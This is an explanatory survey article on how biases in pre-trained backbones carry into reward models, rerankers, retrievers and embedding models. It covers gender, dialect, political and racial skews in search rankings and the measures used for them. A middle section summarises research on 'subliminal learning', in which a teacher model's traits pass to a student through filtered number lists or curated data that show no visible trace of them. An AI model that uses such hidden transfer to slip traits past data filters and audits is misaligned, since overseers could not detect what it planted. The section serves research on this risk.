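If the preferences came from the backbones, they should be present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues therefore took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same 54 prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on prompts about the worst thing. The pre-trained versions, without instruction tuning, differed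 in the same way.

They also compared the backbones by a more roundabout method. Suppose someone wanted to turn Gemma into Llama using reward training alone. What reward model would they need? In theory, reward training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. Working backwards, the reward of an answer must be the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. Leaving out a scaling factor, this gives an implicit reward:

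$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where π is the probability that a model assigns to the answer and *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A positive value (ignoring the constant) marks an answer that Llama finds more probable than Gemma does.

This score is almost useless in its raw form because it ignores how likely the models are to use a word at all. Suppose that Llama gives "freedom" a probability of 20% and Gemma gives it 5%. The log ratio is 1.4. A fragment of code with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in ten billion under Gemma would get 9.2, though both models would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.17 for "freedom" and practically nothing for the code. To test the weighted score, they fine-tuned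 a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and compared it with the original, and the score ranked all ten words at the top.

"Freedom" scored highest of some 85,500 tokens for the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger. Size differences among the public reward models are therefore unlikely to explain their preferences.

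### How much training removes the difference

Similar patterns in a backbone and a finished model do not prove that one caused the other, as the RoBERTa experiments showed. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned backbones, keeping the preference data and every training setting the same. Any remaining difference between the finished models is inherited bias in the strict sense.

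They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each of the backbone's weight matrices *W*₀ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *k* columns, *A* is a short, wide matrix with *k* rows, and α controls the size of the correction. The number *k* is called the rank. At the rank they used, 32, the correction to a 3,072 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2% as many numbers as the matrix.

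In the run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stabilised without closing.

With other datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the final gap shrank with more data, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the pairs made little difference. Because more pairs also meant more training steps, the results don't show whether more varied data or longer training reduced the gap. Full fine-tuning might have removed the gap sooner, since LoRA leaves the original weights in place, but the researchers did not try it.

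The 100,000 figure applies only to one pair of backbones and one kind of preference. A reward model built on a third backbone, Qwen2.5 3B, had an even stronger leaning towards communion than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during the 77,000-pair run, and may have widened. The gap remained after 106,000 pairs.

Another team's reward models showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The team had kept the backbone's language output and added a loss term to preserve the model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, it would matter for recommenders, because Netflix keeps training GenRec on text prediction for much the same reason.

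Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, got a similar result with chat models. They trained every combination of two backbones, two preference datasets and two training methods, then estimated how each model balanced honesty against kindness when, for example, a friend asks about a bad cake. The balance shifted most in the first quarter of training. The backbone appeared to affect the final balance more than the dataset or the training method did.

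Later training can still create new biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models penalise long answers, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. Developers had curated the training data for those models to remove an older preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Because later training induced this bias, changing the backbone would be the wrong remedy.

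### From reward models to rerankers

Many search rerankers are built like reward models. RankLLaMA, for example, is a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026, *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*). It is reasonable to expect rerankers on different backbones to keep different preferences too, but this is an inference, since Christian and colleagues tested no rerankers.

The effect may well be smaller in search. Preference pairs don't determine what the greatest thing ever is, so training on them only loosely constrains how a model scores answers to that question. A query about a library's opening hours has a right answer, and a reranker that has learned its task should find it whatever its backbone. Inherited preferences have more room to affect a query such as "how to choose a career", where hundreds of pages are about equally relevant and some praise independence while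 others praise family.

The evidence on reward models is also narrow. Nearly all of it comes from one-word answers. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer token sequences, but a ranker processes whole documents, in which a word like "freedom" is one of hundreds. The controlled training runs used backbones of only 2 or 3 billion parameters, although LinkedIn's retriever is about that size.

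### Bias in synthetic training data

A model can also pass its preferences to another system by writing or labeling that system's training data, as LinkedIn's LLM evaluator does. A skew that arrives this way is an induced bias, even if it began in the first model's pre-training.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of increasing the share of synthetic text in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned an LLM, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, on real data mixed with text the same LLM had generated, with synthetic text making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the mixture. They studied gender using 3,600 biographies from six occupations, and culture using 2,833 survey questions and answers, with a focus on Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

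Most of the experiments used prompts designed to produce text with a particular kind of bias, such as explicit comparisons between groups or names that hint at a person's background. These experiments show how far deliberately biased text spreads once it is in the training data. The gender experiments also used neutral prompts, which are closer to what an engineer short of data would use.

Synthetic biographies made the model better at recognising men's occupations and worse at recognising women's, at every share of synthetic data and with every kind of bias. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but generally more for men. In a hiring task, it chose Spanish candidates more often and Arabic candidates less often, and the neutral prompts led to the largest disparities.

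Because the total amount of data stayed fixed, adding synthetic text reduced the amount of real text. Having fewer real examples might explain a general loss of accuracy, but it does not easily explain why accuracy rose for men and fell for women. A shortage of synthetic biographies of women is also an unlikely explanation, since Llama, given neutral prompts, wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the occupations, including software engineer. As with the balanced biographies in the RoBERTa experiments, the wording of the biographies probably matters more than how many there are of each gender.

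The results for culture depended on the task. Even a small share of biased text worsened detection of misogyny or homophobia, and larger shares worsened it further. On classification tasks less closely related to the bias, a share of 10 or 20% generally improved performance. The proportion of negative adjectives rose in stories about Arab characters once synthetic text reached 20%, but fell in stories about Spanish characters.

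Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model over several rounds. In each round, half of the training data was new text generated from neutral prompts. The model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women from round to round, and it eventually became less accurate for everyone.

The opposite happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When synthetic text replaced half of 89,600 real biographies, the model recommended lower salaries for men, higher salaries for women, and more women for hiring. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's alignment training had made the model favour under-represented groups, and that its own text then reinforced this. Because synthetic data can push a system away from familiar stereotypes as well as towards them, engineers have to measure the direction for each model.

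They tried three remedies, and none helped everywhere.

| Remedy | How it works | Where it helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Puts a sentence such as "The following text may contain bias" before each synthetic example | Gender classification and salary recommendations, especially with 50% synthetic text |
| Masking | Replaces words that name a group, such as "Arabic", with a blank | Cultural classification with 5% synthetic text, and explicit comparisons between groups |
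| Alignment loss | Adds a penalty for the distance between the average embeddings of real and synthetic text | Classification and salary recommendations, with 5–10% synthetic text |

Masking removes only the cues someone can list in advance, which may be why it worked less well once there was enough synthetic text for subtler cues to add up. The alignment loss compares averages over all the text, so if the synthetic biographies are too flattering to men and too harsh on women, the errors can cancel out and go unpenalized.

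### Subliminal learning

A trait can sometimes pass from one model to another through synthetic data even after a filter has removed every visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. Then they take a "student" that starts from the same model as the teacher and fine-tune it on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student may then name "cat" as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

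Preferences can pass very strongly through generated data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on about 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. With a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

Useful skills can also pass this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment with a teacher model that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. In a variant that adapted only the attention weights, the student reached 59.8% accuracy. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

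### Why a shared backbone matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their argument that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

A simplified case shows why. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait be a small change δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + δ. For any input *x*, let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

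$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

where η is the step size. The second expression can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. This holds for any *x*, whether it is a question about cats or a list of numbers. If the student starts from a different backbone, it has its own matrix *K*, and the step becomes η*K*ᵀ*J*δ. Nothing makes this point along δ, and a move along δ would not have the same meaning in another network anyway.

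The argument does not quite fit the usual experiment, in which the teacher's trait comes from a prompt and its weights do not change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the prompt acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector. This kind of transfer would also depend on the backbone, because the same vector can represent different things in different networks.

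Most attempts to pass a trait between backbones through numbers have failed or had weak effects. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and several preferences fell. In *Beyond Owls*, a student built on a different backbone, Nemotron, got 9.5% of the letter-counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for its control.

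Tang and colleagues showed, however, that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared backbone. They used families of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient of pre-training at a time, and fine-tuned the students on number lists under many settings. Each cell in the table gives the share of students whose preference for the teacher's animal was higher than that of any control student, followed by the median rise among those students in percentage points.

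| What teacher and student share | Pythia (160 million parameters) | OLMo (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole backbone | 97%, 35.3 | 86%, 9.6 |
| Only the random weights before pre-training | 47%, 6.0 | 37%, 2.1 |
| Only the pre-training data | 16%, 1.9 | 48%, 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 | 37%, 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" means the order of the training text, since all the models were trained on the same text. Changing the backbone made the median rise about 40 times smaller in Pythia and about 4 times smaller in OLMo. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its general language ability declined.

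Some of the signal that passes between backbones may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built artificial number lists that matched the teacher's number frequencies but had no pattern in their order. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. If a preference for an animal makes the teacher use certain numbers more often, and models trained on similar text connect the same numbers with the same words, another backbone could pick up part of the signal.

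A shared backbone mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and students that shared the teacher's backbone had no consistent advantage. The signal was also less hidden, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even though the training text contained none. Removing those names from the loss greatly reduced the effect.

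This makes subliminal learning hard to classify as inherited or induced. The preference comes from the training data, which suggests an induced bias. But a bias is inherited if changing the student's backbone would change the result, and the same number lists have little effect on most other backbones.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that this peak at middling ranks came from unsuitable learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists did produce almost no effect, with 3% of answers naming the cat. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in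 Pythia, so the effect does not require LoRA, although LoRA makes it much stronger.

Other ways of keeping a model close to its backbone had the same result. When Feng and colleagues penalized moving far from the original weights, high-rank students that had barely acquired the preference acquired it strongly. They hypothesize that a tightly constrained model cannot fit thousands of number lists one by one, so it learns a simpler change that accounts for all of them, such as a preference for cats. An engineer who chooses light fine-tuning to protect the backbone's abilities may therefore make the model more likely to acquire a teacher's traits.

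Nief and colleagues' other objection is stronger. The preference often appears only when the student has the same system prompt as during fine-tuning. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original system prompt, 13% without it and 9% before fine-tuning. They see this as a sign of weakness, which it may be for a chatbot that receives many different prompts. But a ranker usually receives the same template in training and in use, so it would always meet this condition. An auditor who tested the ranker with a different template could miss the preference.

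All this evidence concerns preferences such as favourite animals and trees, and none of the experiments tested whether gender bias passes through number lists. Search engines also rarely train on random numbers. Their synthetic data are mostly queries, passages and relevance labels, and ordinary text can carry a preference between unrelated backbones. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. Students with other backbones acquired the preference even after strict filtering. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the text, and people and LLM judges could often spot them. If a retailer generates its training queries with one company's model and builds its retriever on another's, it has probably avoided transfer through hidden signals, but the retriever can still acquire preferences from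 the text of the queries.

A model can pass on a preference through the choice of training data, even if it writes none of the data itself. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, researchers start from existing pairs of answers and keep those in which a biased system prompt most increases the teacher's relative probability of the preferred answer. Students trained on these pairs can acquire the bias. Using an LLM to choose the "best" examples from a log of human judgements could accidentally have a similar effect.

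### AI-written queries and AI relevance labels

*Querit-Reranker* (2026) describes a multilingual reranker that learned from teacher models' scores and LLM-written queries. It warns that both may carry biases, including uneven coverage of languages and regions, but does not measure them. Apart from work on retrievers fine-tuned on AI-written passages, such as *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), most of the evidence concerns LLMs that evaluate search results.

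*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that LLM judges rated LLM-based rankers too generously compared with human assessors. It also warns that this bias can become circular. A retriever trained on an LLM's relevance labels learns to return what that LLM marks as relevant, and a similar LLM will then rate it highly. Microsoft's Bing has reportedly used LLM labels alongside expert human ones since late 2022, and regularly checks them against trained assessors' labels. These checks can break the circle if the assessors do not share the model's bias.

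Meng and colleagues turned eight rerankers from three families into judges and had each one evaluate all eight. Each judge rated its own reranker highest, followed by others of the same family. A judge's top rating for its own reranker is almost inevitable, since a judge that derives its labels from its own scores will agree with its own ranking. The higher ratings within a family could come from a shared type of backbone, but members of a family also share a training method, and the experiment does not separate the two. Fein and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reward models rank text from their own backbone's lineage slightly higher on average, which is clearer evidence of a backbone effect.

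Synthetic queries can also reduce a bias, depending on what they replace. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) compared dense retrievers trained on generated queries with retrievers trained on real queries and clicks. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item is equally easy to retrieve and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the places in the results. Training on generated queries lowered the coefficient for narrow queries by about 10% on average. A likely reason is that people mostly click on items that are already popular, whereas a language model can write a query for any item in the catalogue.

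## Gender and other group bias in search rankings

Many results for a query are almost equally relevant, so a dense retriever that associates a job with a gender, even faintly, can rank one group above another when the query contains no gendered words.

### How an association becomes a ranking

Suppose someone searches for "how to become a pilot", and a careers site has two equally useful pages. One follows a man's career and the other a woman's. Imagine embeddings of just two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns becoming a pilot and the second for gender, with positive values for male. The query names no gender, but the backbone's pre-training text contained far more about male pilots, so the query's embedding is *q* = (0.9, 0.1). The man's page is *a* = (0.8, 0.2) and the woman's is *b* = (0.8, −0.2). Their scores are the dot products

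$$q \cdot a = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, \qquad q \cdot b = 0.72 - 0.02 = 0.70$$

The man's page ranks first. The woman's page would need a relevance score of 0.844, about 6% higher, to tie with it. If the site had fifty such pages about men and fifty about women, all the pages about men would rank above all the pages about women.

The gap between the scores is the query's gender component (0.1) times the difference between the pages' gender components (0.4). The gap disappears if either number is zero. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and spread gender over many of them, but the arithmetic is the same.

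Fine-tuning can shrink the query's gender component if enough people who searched for pilots clicked on pages about women, or enlarge it if they mostly clicked on pages about men.

### Measuring the skew of a result list

The usual measures count gendered words in the results. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, introduced one called rank bias. They listed 32 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 32 female ones. In the simpler of their two versions, *m*(*d*) is 1 if passage *d* contains any of the male words and 0 otherwise, and *f*(*d*) does the same for the female words. The rank bias of the first *t* results for a query is

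$$\text{RaB}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(m(d_i) - f(d_i)\big)$$

A positive score means a skew towards men. This score ignores the order within the first *t* results, so they also used a version that averages the rank bias of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on:

$$\text{ARaB}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x$$

In a list of three, this gives the top result 61% of the weight and the last one 11%.

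Both scores are signed, so opposite skews cancel out. A ranker that returned only passages about men for one query and only passages about women for the next would have an average rank bias of zero. The scores also do not adjust for how many passages in the collection mention each gender. Rekabsaz and Schedl point out that this does not distort their comparisons of rankers on the same collection.

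A later measure, NFaiRR, scores each passage for neutrality and adds up the scores. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, show what goes wrong with it, using the query "who is the best football player". If every passage is entirely about men or entirely about women, NFaiRR gives the list the worst possible score, even if half the passages are about each. Their alternative, TExFAIR, looks at the list as a whole. It adds up how much attention each gender's words receive:

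$$E_g = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{n_g(d_r)\,/\,|d_r|}{\log(r+1)}$$

Here *n*<sub>g</sub>(*d*<sub>r</sub>) is the number of words for gender *g* in the passage at rank *r*, and |*d*<sub>r</sub>| is the passage's length. Dividing by the logarithm gives lower ranks less weight. If *p*<sub>m</sub> and *p*<sub>f</sub> are the male and female shares of the total attention, then for two genders with a target of half each, the measure reduces to

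$$\text{TExFAIR} = 1 - \rho\,|p_m - p_f|$$

where ρ is the position-weighted share of passages that contain any gendered word at all. Without ρ, a single "he" in a list of otherwise neutral passages would count as total bias.

Suppose a ranking has three passages of equal length, with two male words in the first, none in the second and two female words in the third. Rank bias is 0, because the first and third passages cancel out. The position-weighted version is 0.5, a strong skew towards men. TExFAIR is 0.77, where 1 is perfect balance. TExFAIR has no sign, so it cannot show which gender the ranking favours. Its ideal is also an equal split for every query, whatever the relevant documents contain. All of these measures depend on word lists, so a passage about a male chemist that uses only his surname counts as neutral.

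### Neural rankers and keyword search

Rekabsaz and Schedl used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real questions from Bing's search logs. They picked the questions whose results were most skewed towards either gender, then had crowd workers label the ones that referred to a gender. This left 1,765 neutral questions, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect". Because they chose questions with skewed results, their findings are useful for comparing rankers but do not show how skewed an ordinary search is.

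One study compared BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, with six neural rerankers. Two were BERT models fine-tuned on the same collection, and four were older, simpler networks. In the top ten results, every ranker returned a larger share of passages with a male word than with a female word. The gap was 3.9 percentage points for BM25, 4.1 to 4.7 for the older networks, 5.2 for the larger BERT model and 5.6 for the smaller one. Across all variants of the measure, the neural rankers were less skewed than BM25 in only 4 of 96 comparisons.

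BERT and BM25 differ in almost every respect, so this comparison is weak evidence about inheritance. In a second, better-designed experiment, Rekabsaz and Schedl trained each of the four older networks twice on the same data, once from random word vectors and once from GloVe, a public set of word vectors pre-trained on a large body of text. Any consistent difference would be inherited from GloVe. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the pre-trained vectors increased the skew or left it unchanged.

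The 64 comparisons are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they are 16 overlapping measurements on each of four networks and the differences are small. By the top-ten measure above, GloVe raised the skew from 4.0 to 4.7 points in the MatchPyramid network and lowered it from 4.5 to 4.3 in PACRR. GloVe is also a much simpler starting point than a language model, because it gives each word the same vector in every context. Rekabsaz and Schedl did not train a BERT ranker from random weights, which would have been a more relevant test for current systems.

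Four years later, Abolghasemi and colleagues got the opposite result: neural rankers measured as fairer than keyword search. They tested ten rankers built on pre-trained language models, using nearly the same neutral questions. BM25, the keyword search method, had the lowest TExFAIR score, at 0.748. The neural rankers scored from 0.752 to 0.773, and the improvement was statistically significant for all but one. BM25 also came last on NFaiRR, and on a second set of 215 questions.

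Both results could be right. BM25 may return lists that lean heavily towards men for some questions and towards women for others, and these would mostly cancel out in a signed average. The pre-trained rankers may return more balanced lists that lean slightly but consistently towards men. The two studies also used different neural models, so the change of measure may not fully explain the different results. Whatever the explanation, it is too simple to say that neural rankers are more biased than keyword search.

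Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested how sensitive the rankers are to gender. They swapped the gendered words throughout the collection, turning "he" into "she" and "son" into "daughter", and compared each ranker's top ten before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, BM25 scored 0.973 on the 215 questions and a BERT reranker scored 0.951. BM25 was the least sensitive to gender but still returned the least balanced lists. A ranker that barely responds to gendered words can still produce skewed results, because the passages that best match the query's words happen to be about men. The swap is limited, as Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves "nurse" and "babysitter" unchanged, though a backbone may associate both with women.

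### Twenty-five retrievers from twenty-five backbones

Training many dense retrievers in the same way from different backbones is a better test of inheritance. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) did this in *MultiContrievers* with 25 versions of BERT that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their pre-training text. They turned each one into a retriever using a contrastive loss, with passages from the same document as positive pairs.

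They first measured how easily a simple classifier could read a person's gender from the embedding of a biography. Retrieval training made this 9–47% easier, depending on the backbone. It also made the models more alike, as ease of reading varied widely among the 25 backbones but much less among the 25 retrievers. Training also made different backbones more alike in the CLIP experiments. But the 25 backbones here had all learned from the same text, so their stereotypes were probably similar from the start, and the experiment cannot show how training would affect differences in stereotypes.

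Next they used real search questions about people and found a gap in accuracy between questions about men and questions about women. To find out whether gender information in the embeddings caused this gap, they removed it. Their method trains a classifier to find the direction that best separates the genders, removes that direction from the embeddings by projection, and repeats until little gender information is left. Accuracy on questions that involved gender fell by about 5 points, so the retrievers had been using the information. Accuracy on other questions about people or things did not change, and the gap between questions about men and questions about women stayed the same.

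Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the questions or the document collection. For example, articles about women may be less informative. This fits their evidence, though their method removes only what a linear classifier can find. It does not rule out the kind of bias in the pilot example, which concerns whose page comes first when the question is about nobody in particular. Their test measured whether the retriever finds the right page when the question is about a woman.

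### Embedding models for recruitment

Recruitment software often compares embeddings of CVs and job adverts, and deleting names, pronouns and titles first is a common precaution against gender bias. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested this precaution on 24,000 synthetic CVs, half for each gender. They trained a classifier to predict gender from each CV's structured data and an embedding of its short biography, and compared nine embedding models. Accuracy was 97–99% or slightly higher with the original biographies and 75–80% after the deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

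The nine models ranged from averages of fixed word vectors to OpenAI's largest embedding model, yet their scores after the deletions were within 6 points of one another. This suggests that most of the remaining clues are in the biographies, and that changing the backbone would not remove them. The language model MPNet scored 77.0% before contrastive fine-tuning and 75.4% after it, so turning it into an embedding model hardly changed how much gender information could be read from it. Such information is necessary for gender bias in the ranking, but its presence does not prove that the ranking is biased.

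Comparing an embedding model with its backbone can easily give a misleading answer. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) used the multilingual model E5 to measure the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, counting lower similarity as more bias. The average was 0.776 for the original model and 0.764 after fine-tuning to tell relevant pairs from irrelevant ones, which was not a significant difference. It fell to 0.599 after distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's scores. Distillation looks as if it introduced a large bias, since the teacher was the original model.

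The similarity between the genders would also fall if distillation had simply spread all the embeddings further apart, men from other men as much as men from women. Yadav checked for this by subtracting the average embedding and, separately, by removing the directions in which the embeddings varied most. The difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, of whether a model places a sentence's opening closer to a stereotyped ending than to a contrary one, supported the finding for only some categories. The claim that distillation increases bias is therefore plausible but unproven.

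Yadav also corrected a statistical error that could easily recur in such audits. An earlier analysis had treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as separate observations, although the pairs came from only a few thousand people. This made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look highly statistically significant.

### Dialect and politics in newer embedding models

Most of these studies used models of about BERT's size, while newer embedding models often start from large language models. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested three of these newer models, each with about 8 billion weights: Qwen3-Embedding, Llama-Nemotron and Octen. They also tested a smaller open model (BGE), an OpenAI model and BM25. They studied clues to the searcher's political leaning and dialect, but not gender.

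The test for political bias used 3,723 pairs of queries about news stories, written by a language model. The two queries in a pair covered the same topic from the same angle, one phrased as a left-leaning reader might phrase it and the other as a right-leaning reader might. The collection had equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story. Every retriever returned more articles that matched the query's leaning. The effect was small in the three large models, equivalent to swapping one article for one of the opposite leaning in about one in eight top-ten lists. It was nearly twice as large in BM25 and OpenAI's model.

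The dialect test used 4,999 health questions in mainstream American English, each rewritten automatically with features of African American Language. The task was to find the doctor's original reply among 112,165 replies. The score for each search was its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right reply comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on. Every retriever scored lower on the rewritten questions than on the originals.

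| Retriever | Loss from rewriting in dialect | Gap between real questions in the two dialects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Octen | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.091 |

BM25 is a keyword search with no backbone model, so at least part of this loss can occur without inherited associations. For example, it doesn't match "docta" with "doctor". The gaps for real questions are harder to interpret because the two groups of patients also asked about different things.

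Tang and colleagues argue that the bias involves more than vocabulary, because most of the gap in the paired tests remained after they statistically controlled for how typical each query's words were of its group. But BM25, which can only match words, also showed a gap after the same control. The control evidently misses some effects of vocabulary, so it cannot establish that the other retrievers respond to anything else. A simple classifier could also identify a query's dialect and leaning from its embedding, which Tang and colleagues rightly describe as a prerequisite for bias beyond vocabulary, not proof of it.

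The differences between the large models might come from their backbones. Llama-Nemotron lost twice as much from the rewriting as Qwen3-Embedding did. But the two were also fine-tuned differently, and the study did not test either backbone separately.

### Image and text retrieval without fine-tuning

The highest correlations between bias in embeddings and bias in search results come from image models that nobody had adapted. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two CLIP models and a related one, BLIP-2, on six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. In one experiment, they compared the embedding *w* of a face with those of 25 pleasant words (*A*) and 25 unpleasant ones (*B*):

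$$\text{es}(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

This is the intrinsic score. For the extrinsic score, they used the same face to search about 20,000 words, each placed in a neutral sentence, and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the top 500 words. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two scores over 1,000 faces from the same group. In other experiments, they searched for images with text or measured how often each group appeared in the results. Across 114 such analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83.

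As in the prompting experiments, a high correlation is expected because both scores come from the same unchanged model. The result applies to products that use such a model without adapting it, and does not show that bias survives adaptation. Of the 114 analyses, 42 were baselines with no social bias to measure, such as whether a pleasant picture retrieves pleasant words. The correlation averaged about 0.82 across the other 72.

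Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial, because its strength varies. When BLIP-2 searched for pictures using a group's name as the query, the correlation was 0.86 for "White women" and 0.51 for "Asian men". They suggest that the models represent some groups less consistently because those groups appear less often in the training data. But each correlation compares items within one group. For Black women, it shows that the faces with the most negative intrinsic scores also retrieve the most negative words, and it would be just as high if Black women as a whole fared no worse than White men. The intrinsic scores do differ between groups. Black women's faces and labels have the most negative associations, and Asian women's have the most positive.

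They also report that bias propagates more strongly in larger and better models. The evidence comes mainly from two CLIP models, one with about 150 million weights and the other with 430 million. In the face experiment, the correlation for White women was 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.88 in the larger. The harmless baseline also rose, from 0.80 to as much as 0.88, so the larger model may simply give more consistent similarities of every kind.

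### When answers and embeddings disagree

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, found a case where a company could be misled if it checked a backbone by asking it questions before building on it. They generated pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with the face hidden and no visible sign of gender, and showed them to four models that accept images and answer in text.

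Three of the four models almost never mentioned a gender when prompted to describe what the person was doing. When prompted to guess the person's gender, all four output "male" for 82–88% of the florists and 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 66% of florists and 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women.

In a small retrieval test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the embedding of each ambiguous picture with those of pictures of clearly recognisable men and women. About 70–80% of the nearest neighbours of florists and preschool teachers were women, but almost none were for construction workers. An image search built on these embeddings could associate florists with women, even though the same model guesses that a florist is a man.

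The researchers call the retrieval test preliminary for two reasons. The embeddings all point in similar directions, which makes nearest neighbours unreliable even after a correction. The reference pictures also showed women indoors in service jobs and men outdoors doing physical work, so the pictures of florists may have matched those of women because of the shop setting. Reference pictures with men and women in the same places would show whether this was the cause.

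Their other measurements make the disagreement more credible. At each layer, they measured how closely the models' internal vectors for each picture matched male and female words. For florists, hairdressers and several other occupations, the vectors were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association weakened sharply towards the last layer and sometimes became male. Two products built on the same backbone could therefore inherit opposite associations if one takes its embeddings from a middle layer and the other from the last. Testing the backbone's answers would not reveal either association, so an audit has to test the same vectors that the product uses.

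## Why retrievers favour AI-written text

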